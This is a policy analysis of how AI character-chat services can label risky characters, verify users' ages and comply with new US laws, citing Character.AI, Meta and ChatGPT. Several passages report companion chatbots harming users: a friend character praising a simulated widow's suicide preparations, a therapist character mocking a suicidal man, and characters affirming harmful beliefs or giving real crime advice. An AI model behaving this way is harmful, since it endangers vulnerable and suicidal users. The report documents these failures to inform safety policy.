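The classifier did worse on individual kinds of harm. Its best F1 scores were 0.71 for persuasion and manipulation, 0.70 for toxic content and only 0.59 for adult content, which existing mature labels are supposed to predict. For comparison, flagging every character would score 0.40 if a quarter of them were unsafer and 0.67 if half were.

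The small number of questions may partly explain this result. Fifty questions spread over 16 kinds of harm leave about three per kind, so each character's score for adult content was mostly luck. A platform could get a better measure by asking each character many more questions about the one kind of harm that its label should predict.

A platform that copied this method would also have to decide which features to use. "Overweight" was among the most useful features for predicting overall risk, but a creator could fairly object to a mature label that depended on a character's weight. Creators can also manipulate the features to reach a wider audience, for example by deleting the word "cruel" from a character's public description without changing its cruel greeting.

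### Comparing the sources of evidence

| Evidence | When the service has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's tag | At publication, almost free | Creators may not know how the character will behave, or may want a larger audience |
| Card text | At publication and after every edit | Many cards are short, and they describe intentions |
| Test conversations | Before release, for as many characters as the budget allows | The result depends on the model and the simulated user |
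| User reports | After someone has met the harm | Users who like a harmful character don't report it |

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 2,468 Character.AI cards. They stress that a card shows only how its creator wants the character to behave. Many cards also define several characters, such as a family or a school class, so a label for the whole card has to reflect the riskiest of them.

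The same study shows that creation checks and user reports can both fail. Character.AI checked new cards for forbidden keywords, yet the researchers found a character whose description called him a paedophile. The character was still there several months after they reported him.

User reports are least useful for detecting relational harm. A girl who believes that a vampire character is the only one who understands her has no reason to complain about him. User reports also conflict. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Character.AI users complained of too much sexual content and others of too little.

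Test conversations come closest to measuring what users will encounter, but short tests are imprecise. With 50 questions and a true rate of around 65%, chance can move one character's score by about 13 points in either direction, which is as large as the difference between a cruel character and the platform's average. A platform would need roughly 350 questions per character to bring the margin down to 5 points.

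Single questions also fail to measure relational harm, however many of them a platform asks. Wei and colleagues started a new chat for every question, so no relationship could develop. A question about manipulation tests whether the vampire will help with it on request, not whether he would manipulate the girl himself over three weeks. Testing for that requires a simulated user and a long conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* tried lengths of 10 to 30 turns, found that most conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth, and chose 20. Such a test would still miss dependence that takes months to develop.

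Given these weaknesses, a service could check characters in stages. It would hide each new character from minors until the character's card passes an automatic check. Characters that pass would be tested in long conversations once they attract enough users, or sooner if their cards involve romance, therapy or cruelty. If a user reports a character, the service would hide it from minors again while retesting it.

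### Setting the threshold

A low threshold takes harmless characters away from teenagers, and a high one leaves them with harmful ones. Let p be the probability that a character is harmful, H the cost of leaving a harmful character available and L the cost of hiding a harmless one. Hiding the character is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (L + H)

If a service considers H nine times as large as L, it should hide any character with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. H is smaller for adults, who can choose unpleasant fiction for themselves, so their threshold should be higher. H and L are moral judgements that no test can supply, but a service that writes them down at least has to state how many harmless characters it would hide to block one harmful one.

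This rule needs a fixed definition of "harmful". Wei and colleagues' cut-off doesn't provide one, because it depends on the average rate of unsafe answers. It would label about a sixth of characters "unsafer" whether that average was 5% or 80%. If each platform applied the cut-off to its own catalogue, a character that gave unsafe answers 75% of the time would count as "safer" on Joyland, where the average is 80%, though its rate would be far above the average on LoveScape.

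An absolute cut-off avoids this. A service could, for example, require every character for teenagers to score below 0.25, as all ten general models did. On a platform with an average of 0.65, the typical humble character would fail by 30 points, and hardly any characters would remain. The platform would then have to improve its model or close character chat to teenagers, a choice that a relative threshold would have hidden.

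### Relabelling

Creators can edit their characters after publication, so a creator could publish a mild-mannered librarian, receive a label for all ages and then rewrite her as a mature character. To prevent this, a service can attach each label to one version of the card. When the text changes, it can withdraw the label until the automatic check, which takes only seconds, has run on the new version.

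A change of model requires more work. The service can keep a fixed sample of a few hundred characters of all kinds, including villains, lovers and friends, and repeat the same test conversations with each new model. If the results stay within the margin of error, the service can keep the old labels. If the results for one group get worse, the service needs to retest that group, and a classifier trained on the old model's answers needs new training data.

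Only the platform can reliably decide which characters count as mature. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* notes that companies update companion products without publishing version numbers, so an outside rater, such as a regulator or the publisher of a parents' guide, may not know that its ratings are out of date.

### Four hard cases

A pirate captain in a children's story who wants to steal the hero's treasure shouldn't get a mature label just for being a villain, since children's books are full of villains. He is also perhaps the user's enemy, and both traits are associated with high unsafe response rates. On a platform where the average rate is 0.65, a typical villain's is above 0.80. The label should depend on whether he gives advice that applies outside the story. Wei and colleagues worry about criminal characters who give real advice on committing crimes.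 If a 9-year-old asks the captain how to rob a ship, he can tell a story about cannons and a parrot. If he also explains how to steal from a shop, he should get the label until the platform has fixed the problem, and the platform should check whether its other characters give the same advice.

A kind, attentive boyfriend character is hard to classify because compassionate characters have low rates and lovers have high ones. His kindness is also a poor guide to whether he is safe. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) judged 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to simulated users harmful. The harm came most often from chatbots supporting and agreeing with users who expressed harmful beliefs or risky intentions, and less often from open hostility. In the crisis tests, the friend character praised a simulated widow's preparations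 for suicide as loving and practical.

A service can therefore label this character by the relationship that his card sets up, even if he is pleasant. A rule that every romantic partner is for adults only is easy to apply and hard to dispute. But it would remove the shy school crushes that Lee and Joseph found to be so popular, and it would miss a character who starts as a friend and becomes a boyfriend in the tenth message.

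A therapist's card usually contains nothing sexual or violent, and doctors and nurses were among the safest occupations in the single-question tests. The "Psychologist" on Character.AI had 197 million chats and greeted users by asking what had brought them there. Lee and Joseph observe that a platform can easily put a warning on such a greeting but will struggle to control the conversation that follows. In one crisis test, the therapist character mocked a suicidal man for his drinking and told him that his wife was disappointed.

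One badly designed therapist shows that a respectable occupation on a character's card isn't enough to establish that the character is safe, though it doesn't prove that all therapist characters are dangerous. A service should hide therapist characters from minors unless they pass long tests with users in distress. A mature label wouldn't have kept the character from the suicidal man, who was an adult, so a character that fails these tests shouldn't be available to adults in its current form either.

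Suppose a 12-year-old wants to interview Ivan the Terrible for a history essay. Cruel characters tend to have high rates of unsafe replies, but royal characters tend to have low ones, and he is both. A keyword check would find torture and murder in his character card, but it would also find them in her history textbook. A more useful test is to ask him what a pupil would ask, such as why he had people killed, whether he regrets it and whether a ruler today should do the same. He can defend himself in character, but he should be labelled mature if he urges her to admire massacres or despise a group of people. If his only fault is that he invents battles, he is a bad source for pupils of any age, and a mature label would not make him more accurate.

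## Deciding which users the restriction applies to

A mature label on the vampire character protects a 15-year-old only if the service knows that she is 15. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of how chatbots restrict access by age, divides the ways a service can learn her age into three: asking her, estimating it from her behaviour or face, and verifying it with something like a government ID. A parent can also vouch for her age.

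Every method can miss a minor, who then sees the adult catalogue, or wrongly flag an adult, who then loses access to it.

### Declared age

The simplest method is to ask for a birth date and believe the answer. This intrudes very little on users' privacy, but its error rate varies with how many of them have a reason to lie, and hiding a service's most popular characters from under-18s gives those users a reason.

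Some users are never asked their age. Koh points out that Google stops Gemini from playing harmful characters with registered users under 18, but anyone can talk to Gemini without an account.

The state attorneys general who investigated Character.AI think declared ages didn't reliably identify minors on the service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including over 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. The states told the bankruptcy court that the company had probably recorded many other minors as adults. They want any buyer to use age checks that don't rely only on self-declared birth dates.

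In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the authority cited inadequate age verification. The authority also found that Luka lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing users' emotional data and was not open enough about how it used data, particularly minors' data. A company that collected more data about every user to verify ages could therefore fix the first problem but make the others worse.

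### Estimates from behaviour

A service can also guess users' ages from how they use it. ChatGPT's system looks at the times of day when someone is active, how long the account has existed and the age given at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If it predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that an adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by taking a selfie.

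The best available error rate comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It reported that OpenAI's system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so about 12 million of them would be misclassified at that rate. OpenAI keeps adjusting the system, and the rate may have fallen since.

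The article didn't say how often adults are mistaken for teenagers, but it does happen. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. Most users don't have to hand over anything new, but the service has to analyse everyone's habits to find the teenagers.

The method is also weakest when an account is new, because the system has no usage history and little to go on except the birth date the user typed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time, and that an account can move to the teen version after its owner has been using the adult one. A minor could therefore talk to a restricted character for weeks before losing access.

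### Facial estimation

Facial estimation software predicts a person's age from a photograph. Developers train it on pictures of people whose ages they know. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't have to identify the person, and the service can delete the picture afterwards.

Even good age-estimation software is wrong by an average of two years or more for people aged 18 to 24, so a service that admitted everyone with an estimate of 18 or older would let in many 17-year-olds. The usual remedy is a challenge age above the legal limit. With a challenge age of 25, the service admits anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for more proof. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that an Australian government trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, and so concluded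 that services need such a buffer.

The most thorough tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' software on large sets of official photographs. The table uses results for immigration-office photographs from the August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). It shows two well-known vendors and the algorithm that admitted the most minors.

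| Algorithm and challenge age | 14-year-olds admitted | 17-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds asked for more proof | Adults aged 18 to 71 asked for more proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 88.0% | 12.6% |
| Regula, 28 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 96.9% | 19.0% |
| Yoti, 25 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 75.8% | 9.2% |
| Yoti, 28 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 92.7% | 15.2% |
| Weakest entry, 25 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 28.3% | 4.8% |

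The choice of vendor matters a great deal, since the weakest algorithm admitted more than half of the 17-year-olds. A higher challenge age keeps out more minors but sends more adults to a second check. The last column makes the number of adults affected look small because it gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and software rarely mistakes a 60-year-old for a 24-year-old. A character platform full of students would have to ask most of its adult users for more proof of age.

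Error rates also differ between groups. With a challenge age of 25, Yoti's software admitted 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, Regula's software admitted about 7% of girls and 0.3% of boys. The sample of East African boys was small, so their true rate could easily be twice as high, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

Vendors' own figures can show lower error rates than NIST's. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cites a 99.3% success rate for Yoti with 13- to 17-year-olds, which would mean it misses 0.7% of them. In NIST's tests, Yoti missed an average of 3.3% across ages 14 to 17, nearly five times as many. The two tests may have used different photographs and thresholds, so a service should ask a vendor for both before relying on its figure.

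Results at home could be worse than NIST's. Most algorithms did worse on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam, than on the immigration-office ones. In a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers, the age estimates varied as he talked, smiled and frowned. NIST also did not test make-up, disguises or other attempts to fool the software. The technology is still improving, though. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* put the lowest rate of wrongly admitted minors at 1.7% in May 2026, for a challenge age of 25.

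### Identity documents

A passport or driving licence gives an exact birth date, so a document check has no range of ages where the result is uncertain. Its errors come from people who use someone else's document and from adults who don't have one. NIST's tests don't cover this step. A service with 18.9 million adult accounts would shut out 189,000 of them for every 1% of its adult users who lack a usable document.

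An ID check also links people's legal names to conversations they might not have had under their own name. OpenAI, which may ask for ID in some cases, called this a "privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to such records. The company planned to auction users' private chats, along with their IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores it had given flagged users. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement put no limits on what the buyer could do with the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected. If the company had also kept passport scans, a buyer could have linked the chats to users' real names.

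A service can reduce this risk by storing only the answer, "over 18" or "under 18", and deleting the document. But the Australian trial found that some suppliers were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*.

### Parental linking

With parental linking, an adult tells the service that an account belongs to a child and usually gets some control over it. The CHATBOT Act, proposed in the US Senate, would require family accounts for children under 13, with safeguards set to the most protective level by default (summarized in Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Ambrose prefers a version that works on the device. A parent would mark a phone or tablet as a child's once, and every app and website with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark.

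A link to a parent's account is good evidence that a user is a child, but not having one doesn't show that a user is an adult. The share of minors the restriction misses depends on how many parents set up a link, and those missed are likely to include children who get little parental attention.

Having parents confirm a user's age takes almost no privacy from adults, but it can invade a teenager's privacy more than a selfie check would. The CHATBOT Act would have services collect logs of children's conversations, and Ambrose warns that this could expose teenagers who ask about their sexuality or health and whose parents don't act in their best interests. A service can avoid most of this risk by letting parents confirm an age and block characters without letting them read the chats.

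### What the errors add up to

On a service as large as Character.AI, even small error rates affect many people. Suppose 2.1 million of its 21 million US accounts belong to minors and 18.9 million to adults. A detector that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults would restrict 1.89 million minors and the same number of adults. It would miss 210,000 minors.

Those error rates are only illustrative. In general, if m is the share of users who are minors, c the share of minors the detector catches and f the share of adults it wrongly flags, then

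adults as a share of those restricted = f(1 − m) ÷ [f(1 − m) + cm]

Adults outnumber minors nine to one here, so f matters more than it seems to.

With the 12% miss rate reported for ChatGPT, the detector would miss 252,000 minors. Nobody can work out how many adults it would restrict, because f, the share of adults it wrongly flags, hasn't been published. By the formula, f could be no more than about 1.1% if adults are to make up less than a tenth of the restricted users.

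Based on NIST's tests, if every user had to take a selfie, Yoti's software with a challenge age of 25 would admit about 70,000 minors, assuming equal numbers at each age from 14 to 17. It would also require more proof from 1.7 million adults if their ages were spread evenly from 18 to 71, or 14.3 million if they were all 20. Those adults could regain access only by passing another check.

The problem is harder than this calculation suggests, because the 2.1 million are only the users who said they were under 18. The service needs a detector to find the minors who claimed to be adults, and nobody knows how many there are. If there were another 2.1 million, relying on declared ages would miss half of all minors. Running the 90%/10% detector on everyone who claimed to be an adult would cut the number missed to 210,000, but it would also flag 1.68 million real adults.

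A service can spare most adults a document check by checking age in stages. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial describes a platform that starts with behaviour, asks for a face scan if the result is uncertain, and requests a document only as a last resort. This works well for adults, since a later stage can correct an earlier mistake, but minors who pass the first stage are never checked again. If the first stage misses 12% of minors and the face scan then passes 3% of those it caught, about 15% of minors get through in total. The first stage should therefore be the strictest about letting people through, even though it will flag more adults.

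### Vulnerable adults

Age is easy to write into a rule but is a poor guide to how well someone copes with a manipulative AI companion. A lonely girl is no safer on her eighteenth birthday than she was the day before. A rule for all minors also treats 7-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same. The digital-rights group EFF makes this criticism of the GUARD Act, a US bill that would ban AI companions for everyone under 18.

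When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project objected that adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to be about adults, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Some evidence supports her concern. Mills describes a Stanford study from August 2026 in which people who sought emotional support from Character.AI and had few offline ties became lonelier over time and had lower well-being. The companion may not have caused the decline, but a careful service would want to notice these users, and it can't identify them by their birth dates.

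Other signals might identify users who are in crisis or dependent on a character. A user in crisis may mention suicide, describe a method or say goodbye. Dependence shows more slowly, through sessions that get longer every week, chats through the night, fewer mentions of friends, and distress when the character is unavailable. These signals come from using the service, so they appear only after the user has been given access.

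A service could run the gate again whenever a signal appears, much as ChatGPT revises its age predictions. But people in crisis are a much smaller group than minors, which makes false alarms far more common. If 1% of users are in crisis and a detector again catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about eleven out of twelve people flagged will not be in crisis. (These are invented numbers, and a detector that waits for explicit statements should do better.)

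Taking away the character can also hurt the person the restriction is meant to help. Replika users reported grief when the company restricted romantic features in 2023. A mild response makes more sense when most flags are false, because showing a crisis line takes only a few seconds of an unaffected user's time, while losing a companion of two years is a great loss to a dependent user. California and several other states have crisis-referral rules like New York's, and even Ambrose, who opposes most chatbot rules, supports them.

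These signals are also sensitive health information. Character.AI tried to sell its risk scores, among other things, so a service that calculates such scores should delete them once it no longer needs them.

### Should the law require age checks?

In the Straits Times, Koh argues for mandatory age checks. Companies currently set their own rules. Anthropic requires an account and disables those it judges to belong to minors, while others let people chat without registering. If only some services check ages, Koh expects users to move to the ones with the fewest restrictions. Singapore offers a model. Since April 2026, its app stores have had to keep under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. Parents who have lost children also want mandatory checks. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, one told a Senate subcommittee that proper age verification would save many lives.

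Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age checks for all users. Declared ages are easy to fake, and ID checks are invasive and exclude adults without documents. Laws that apply only to "sexual" or "violent" conversations would leave services to decide whether a question about sexual orientation or a war counts. Bans enforced by age checks would also cut teenagers off from support available at any hour, and many teenagers would get around the bans. Ambrose objects less to age estimation, which is more private than an ID check, but would rather let parents decide through the device setting.

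Supporters of mandatory checks can reply that the device setting is voluntary, so it doesn't protect children whose parents never switch it on. The objection about ID is also weaker if most adults can pass with a face estimate and the service deletes the photograph. This helps 40-year-olds more than 20-year-olds, most of whom would still need to show a document.

Ambrose, in turn, can use the argument about migration. Teenagers can move to a foreign service that doesn't obey the national law, where they may meet worse characters. Adults would then have given up their privacy for less protection than the law was meant to provide. How much less depends on how many teenagers leave, and neither side offers a figure.

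A law can also lead to age checks without mentioning them. EFF argues that the CHATBOT Act does this, because its duties apply whenever a company has reason to believe a user is a minor. A cautious company will check everyone to avoid liability. The SAFE KIDS Act, another Senate proposal, is more direct and would have services treat unverified users as children, according to the Office of Senator Curtis (2026).

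In Koh's article, Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, suggests making youth safety filters the default for everyone. That would avoid the dispute, require no age check and protect the lonely 30-year-old too, but adults would lose the darker fiction that gating is supposed to preserve for them.

A character platform can give everyone the catalogue for minors and ask for proof of age only when someone wants a character labelled mature. Adults who only want to practise French with a baker character would never have to prove their age. The more characters the platform labels mature, the more adults it has to check, and if it labels every romantic partner and every cruel villain that way, it will have to check most of them.

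## Choosing what to switch off: some characters, all character chat or relationship behaviour

How many adults have to prove their age depends on what a service withholds from people who haven't. It can withhold some characters, all character chat, or the behaviour that makes a character feel like a friend. Character.AI went from withholding some characters to withholding all character chat in under a year. Meta announced the same change three months after describing its short list of characters for teenagers. New York's legislators chose to restrict friend-like behaviour instead, in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

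### Withholding some characters

In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18. The company designed it to answer more conservatively, especially about romance, and paired it with a smaller catalogue that left out characters linked to mature or sensitive subjects. The aim was to make teenagers less likely to come across suggestive material or prompt a character to produce it. By the time the company closed chat to under-18s in November 2025, it had also blocked characters based on celebrities and popular fiction.

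The celebrity and fiction rule is easy to apply, because a reviewer can usually tell from a name whether a character comes from a film, but it is a weak guide to risk. At least a quarter of the site's characters came from fandoms, and many of those were harmless, while the rule didn't cover a jealous boyfriend character that a user had invented. The separate model may have mattered more, since the choice of model generally affects safety more than the choice of character. But a teenager could avoid all of these limits by giving a false birth date, and adults who tested the service with child accounts still received harmful replies.

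Meta used a much shorter list. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, but not romance. Character.AI had started with everything its users created and removed what looked unsuitable. If a service instead offers only characters it has approved, a labelling mistake is more likely to block a harmless character than to expose a teenager to a harmful one.

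Meta enforced the limits using the birth dates that teenagers gave, and also looked for accounts that probably belonged to teenagers who had claimed to be adults. It also restricted what the short list of approved characters could discuss, telling designers to keep the characters out of conversations that encouraged self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

Even with these rules, a list of approved topics doesn't stop a character from becoming a user's closest confidant. A football coach is a suitable character for a 15-year-old, but if she tells him every night that she has no friends, he can take on that role without leaving the approved list. General models with no character card drifted towards it in simulated conversations about personal problems.

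Meta also planned tools that would let parents block a single character, switch off one-on-one character chats altogether and see which topics their children discussed with the chatbots. Mosseri and Wang said that parents worry about whom their children interact with, what they see and whether their time is well spent. Blocking single characters best addresses the first worry, because families differ about which characters they find acceptable. It does less for safety, because parents see a character's name and subject but no test results, and may block one character while another that runs on the same model stays available.

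These controls were due to launch on Instagram in early 2026. On 23 January, before they launched, Meta announced that it would block teenagers from all its AI characters.

### Closing all character chat

Meta called this a temporary, worldwide pause while it built a new version of its characters. The pause covered users with a teenager's birth date and those Meta suspected of being teenagers. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, with protections for their age. Meta promised that the parental controls would apply to the new characters, but gave no date for them. It revised the announcement in April 2026, after its settlement with the Motion Picture Association, but did not announce an end to the pause.

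Character.AI gave a different reason when it announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It said regulators and journalists had asked how such chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. Choosing characters more carefully can't resolve that concern, because it is about the hours spent talking and the attachment that may follow, which even a kind, well-behaved character could cause.

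The company phased the change in with a daily limit that started at two hours and shrank. It built its own model to estimate ages and used an outside company to verify them. Teenagers could still use other features, including interactive stories that offered them choices. Because the rule applies to "open-ended" chat, it covers a conversation in which the girl can type anything and the vampire replies, but not a story in which she chooses whether the heroine opens the coffin.

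#### The bankruptcy and the sale

On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

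The ban may not have caused the failure, even though it came first. Accounts with a declared age under 18 made up about a tenth of the company's US accounts in March 2025. Those users may have been unusually active, and other teenagers had registered as adults, so the ban could have reduced the company's traffic by more than a tenth. But the company also faced lawsuits from families over harm their children had suffered before the ban, and it settled several of them in 2026. Separating these effects would require the company's revenue by age group before and after November 2025, and an estimate of what it might have paid in further lawsuits if it had kept teenagers on the service.

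Character.AI announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer had existed for less than three weeks and had opened at $10 million. A judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the buyer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects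 to complete them around the end of the month.

Adults' accounts and chat histories will pass to the buyer so that those users can continue with the same characters. Character.AI promised not to transfer under-18 accounts or their data, which answers part of the state attorneys general's objection. But the company can hold back only accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 21-year-old, her account will be transferred with the adults' accounts unless the company's newer age checks have identified her as a minor.

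The ban on open-ended chat was also the company's own policy. Smirks and Pangs has made a general commitment to high safety standards, but a new owner can reverse a policy unless a law or binding agreement prevents it.

#### The GUARD Act

The *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would legally require such closures. Every user of an AI companion would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts, and they could reopen each one only after verifying that its owner was an adult. They would have to repeat the check periodically. They could not rely on a typed birth date, or on the user sharing a device or internet address with a known adult. Anyone the check identified as a minor would lose access to every AI companion the company offered.

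The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction and meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that it shows affection for users or engages with their emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The vampire would clearly qualify. A general assistant that comforts a girl after a break-up might too, because the first condition doesn't require a character.

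EFF acknowledges that senators narrowed the bill after an earlier version could have covered nearly every chatbot and some search tools. It still finds the definition unclear and worries that a customer-service bot could count as a companion because it responds to frustration with sympathy. The bill excludes services that give limited replies and can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, which weakens this example, but the concern is more serious for general-purpose assistants.

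EFF's point about parents is harder to answer. The bill has no exception for a family that wants a shy teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot, or for a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. Meta's planned controls would have let parents decide in both cases.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The amended text went to the full Senate on 11 May but appears to have stalled there while other proposals moved ahead. In June the House passed its own package on children's online safety, but differences from the Senate's versions left the package's future unclear, according to PYMNTS (*House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*,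 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four more proposals, some covering chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash between the two chambers.

By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included a child-safety measure from Senator Hawley. That measure, which is separate from the GUARD Act, would let victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). If the GUARD Act has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

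### Banning relationship behaviour

New York's law leaves characters in the catalogue but regulates how they may behave. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, and introduced it in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate. The Assembly passed it without a dissenting vote on 5 June (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October and promised that minors would no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

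The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The examples in the right-hand column are invented, and a court might disagree about some of them.

| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Example of a likely breach |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I was born in Nassau, the son of a sailmaker." |
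| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | "As your coach, I expect you here tomorrow." |
| Present output as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals | "It would break my heart if you left now." |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're cleverer than all your teachers." |
| Bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote | "You seem lonely tonight." |
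| Use health, well-being or personal information from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session | Mentioning her parents' divorce, which she described last week |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "Nobody really knows whether I'm a program." |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general specifies | Depends on future regulations |
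| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Continuing a romantic scene instead of showing a crisis line |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct | An explicit love scene |

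Ordinary content filters already check for some of these behaviours, such as explicit scenes and encouragement to self-harm. Most of the others would pass. For example, "You seem lonely tonight" contains nothing sexual, violent or illegal.

#### What remains of a character

The first ban may affect character platforms more than the governor's speech suggested, because almost every character is supposed to be human, alive or capable of human emotions, including the French baker, the pirate captain and Ivan the Terrible. Read literally, the rule would forbid a 12-year-old's interview with Ivan for a history essay as soon as he recalled his childhood in the Kremlin, even if he flattered nobody and kept no secrets. Even if the vampire doesn't count as alive, he would break the rule by saying he missed someone, since that is a human emotion.

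A chatbot could probably still tell stories about these characters, because a line such as "The captain drew his sword and asked who had taken the map" suggests nothing about the chatbot itself. A service could offer teenagers narrated adventures instead of conversations with the captain, much as Character.AI kept its interactive stories when it closed open-ended chat. If the attorney general and the courts read the first ban literally, the behaviour rule would close most character chat to minors in New York without removing any characters from the catalogue.

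#### Age checks, exemptions and penalties

An operator may provide the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An operator therefore can't provide them without checking the user's age. Operators that give every user the restricted version don't have to check ages.

Until the attorney general's regulations on age checks take effect, the law sets its own standard. An operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

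The law's exemptions for customer-service bots and narrow work tools apply only if the product can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT therefore isn't exempt even when a pupil uses it for chemistry homework.

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law does not define how to count violations. If a court counted each reply, an operator whose character told 1,000 teenagers once each that it had missed them could face up to $25 million in penalties. The law also voids any clause in a user agreement that waives these liabilities. It does not apply while the user is outside New York, so a service may have to treat the same user differently when she leaves the state.

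### California's approach

California's SB 243, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, does not stop a character from simulating a relationship with a minor, for example by saying it missed her. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. During long conversations, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

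The word "knows" gives operators a reason not to check users' ages, because a company takes on extra duties for every minor it identifies. New York's law removes this incentive by treating users of unknown age as minors.

| | New York's law | SB 243 | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What minors lose | Twelve kinds of behaviour | Mainly sexual content | All AI companions |
| If the user's age is unknown | Restricted version | Minors' rules don't apply | No access to companions |
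| Who can sue | State attorney general | Users who suffer an injury | US attorney general; states, for court orders only |
| Money at stake, per violation | Up to $25,000 | $1,000, or actual damages if higher | Up to $250,000 |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bill that has passed committee |

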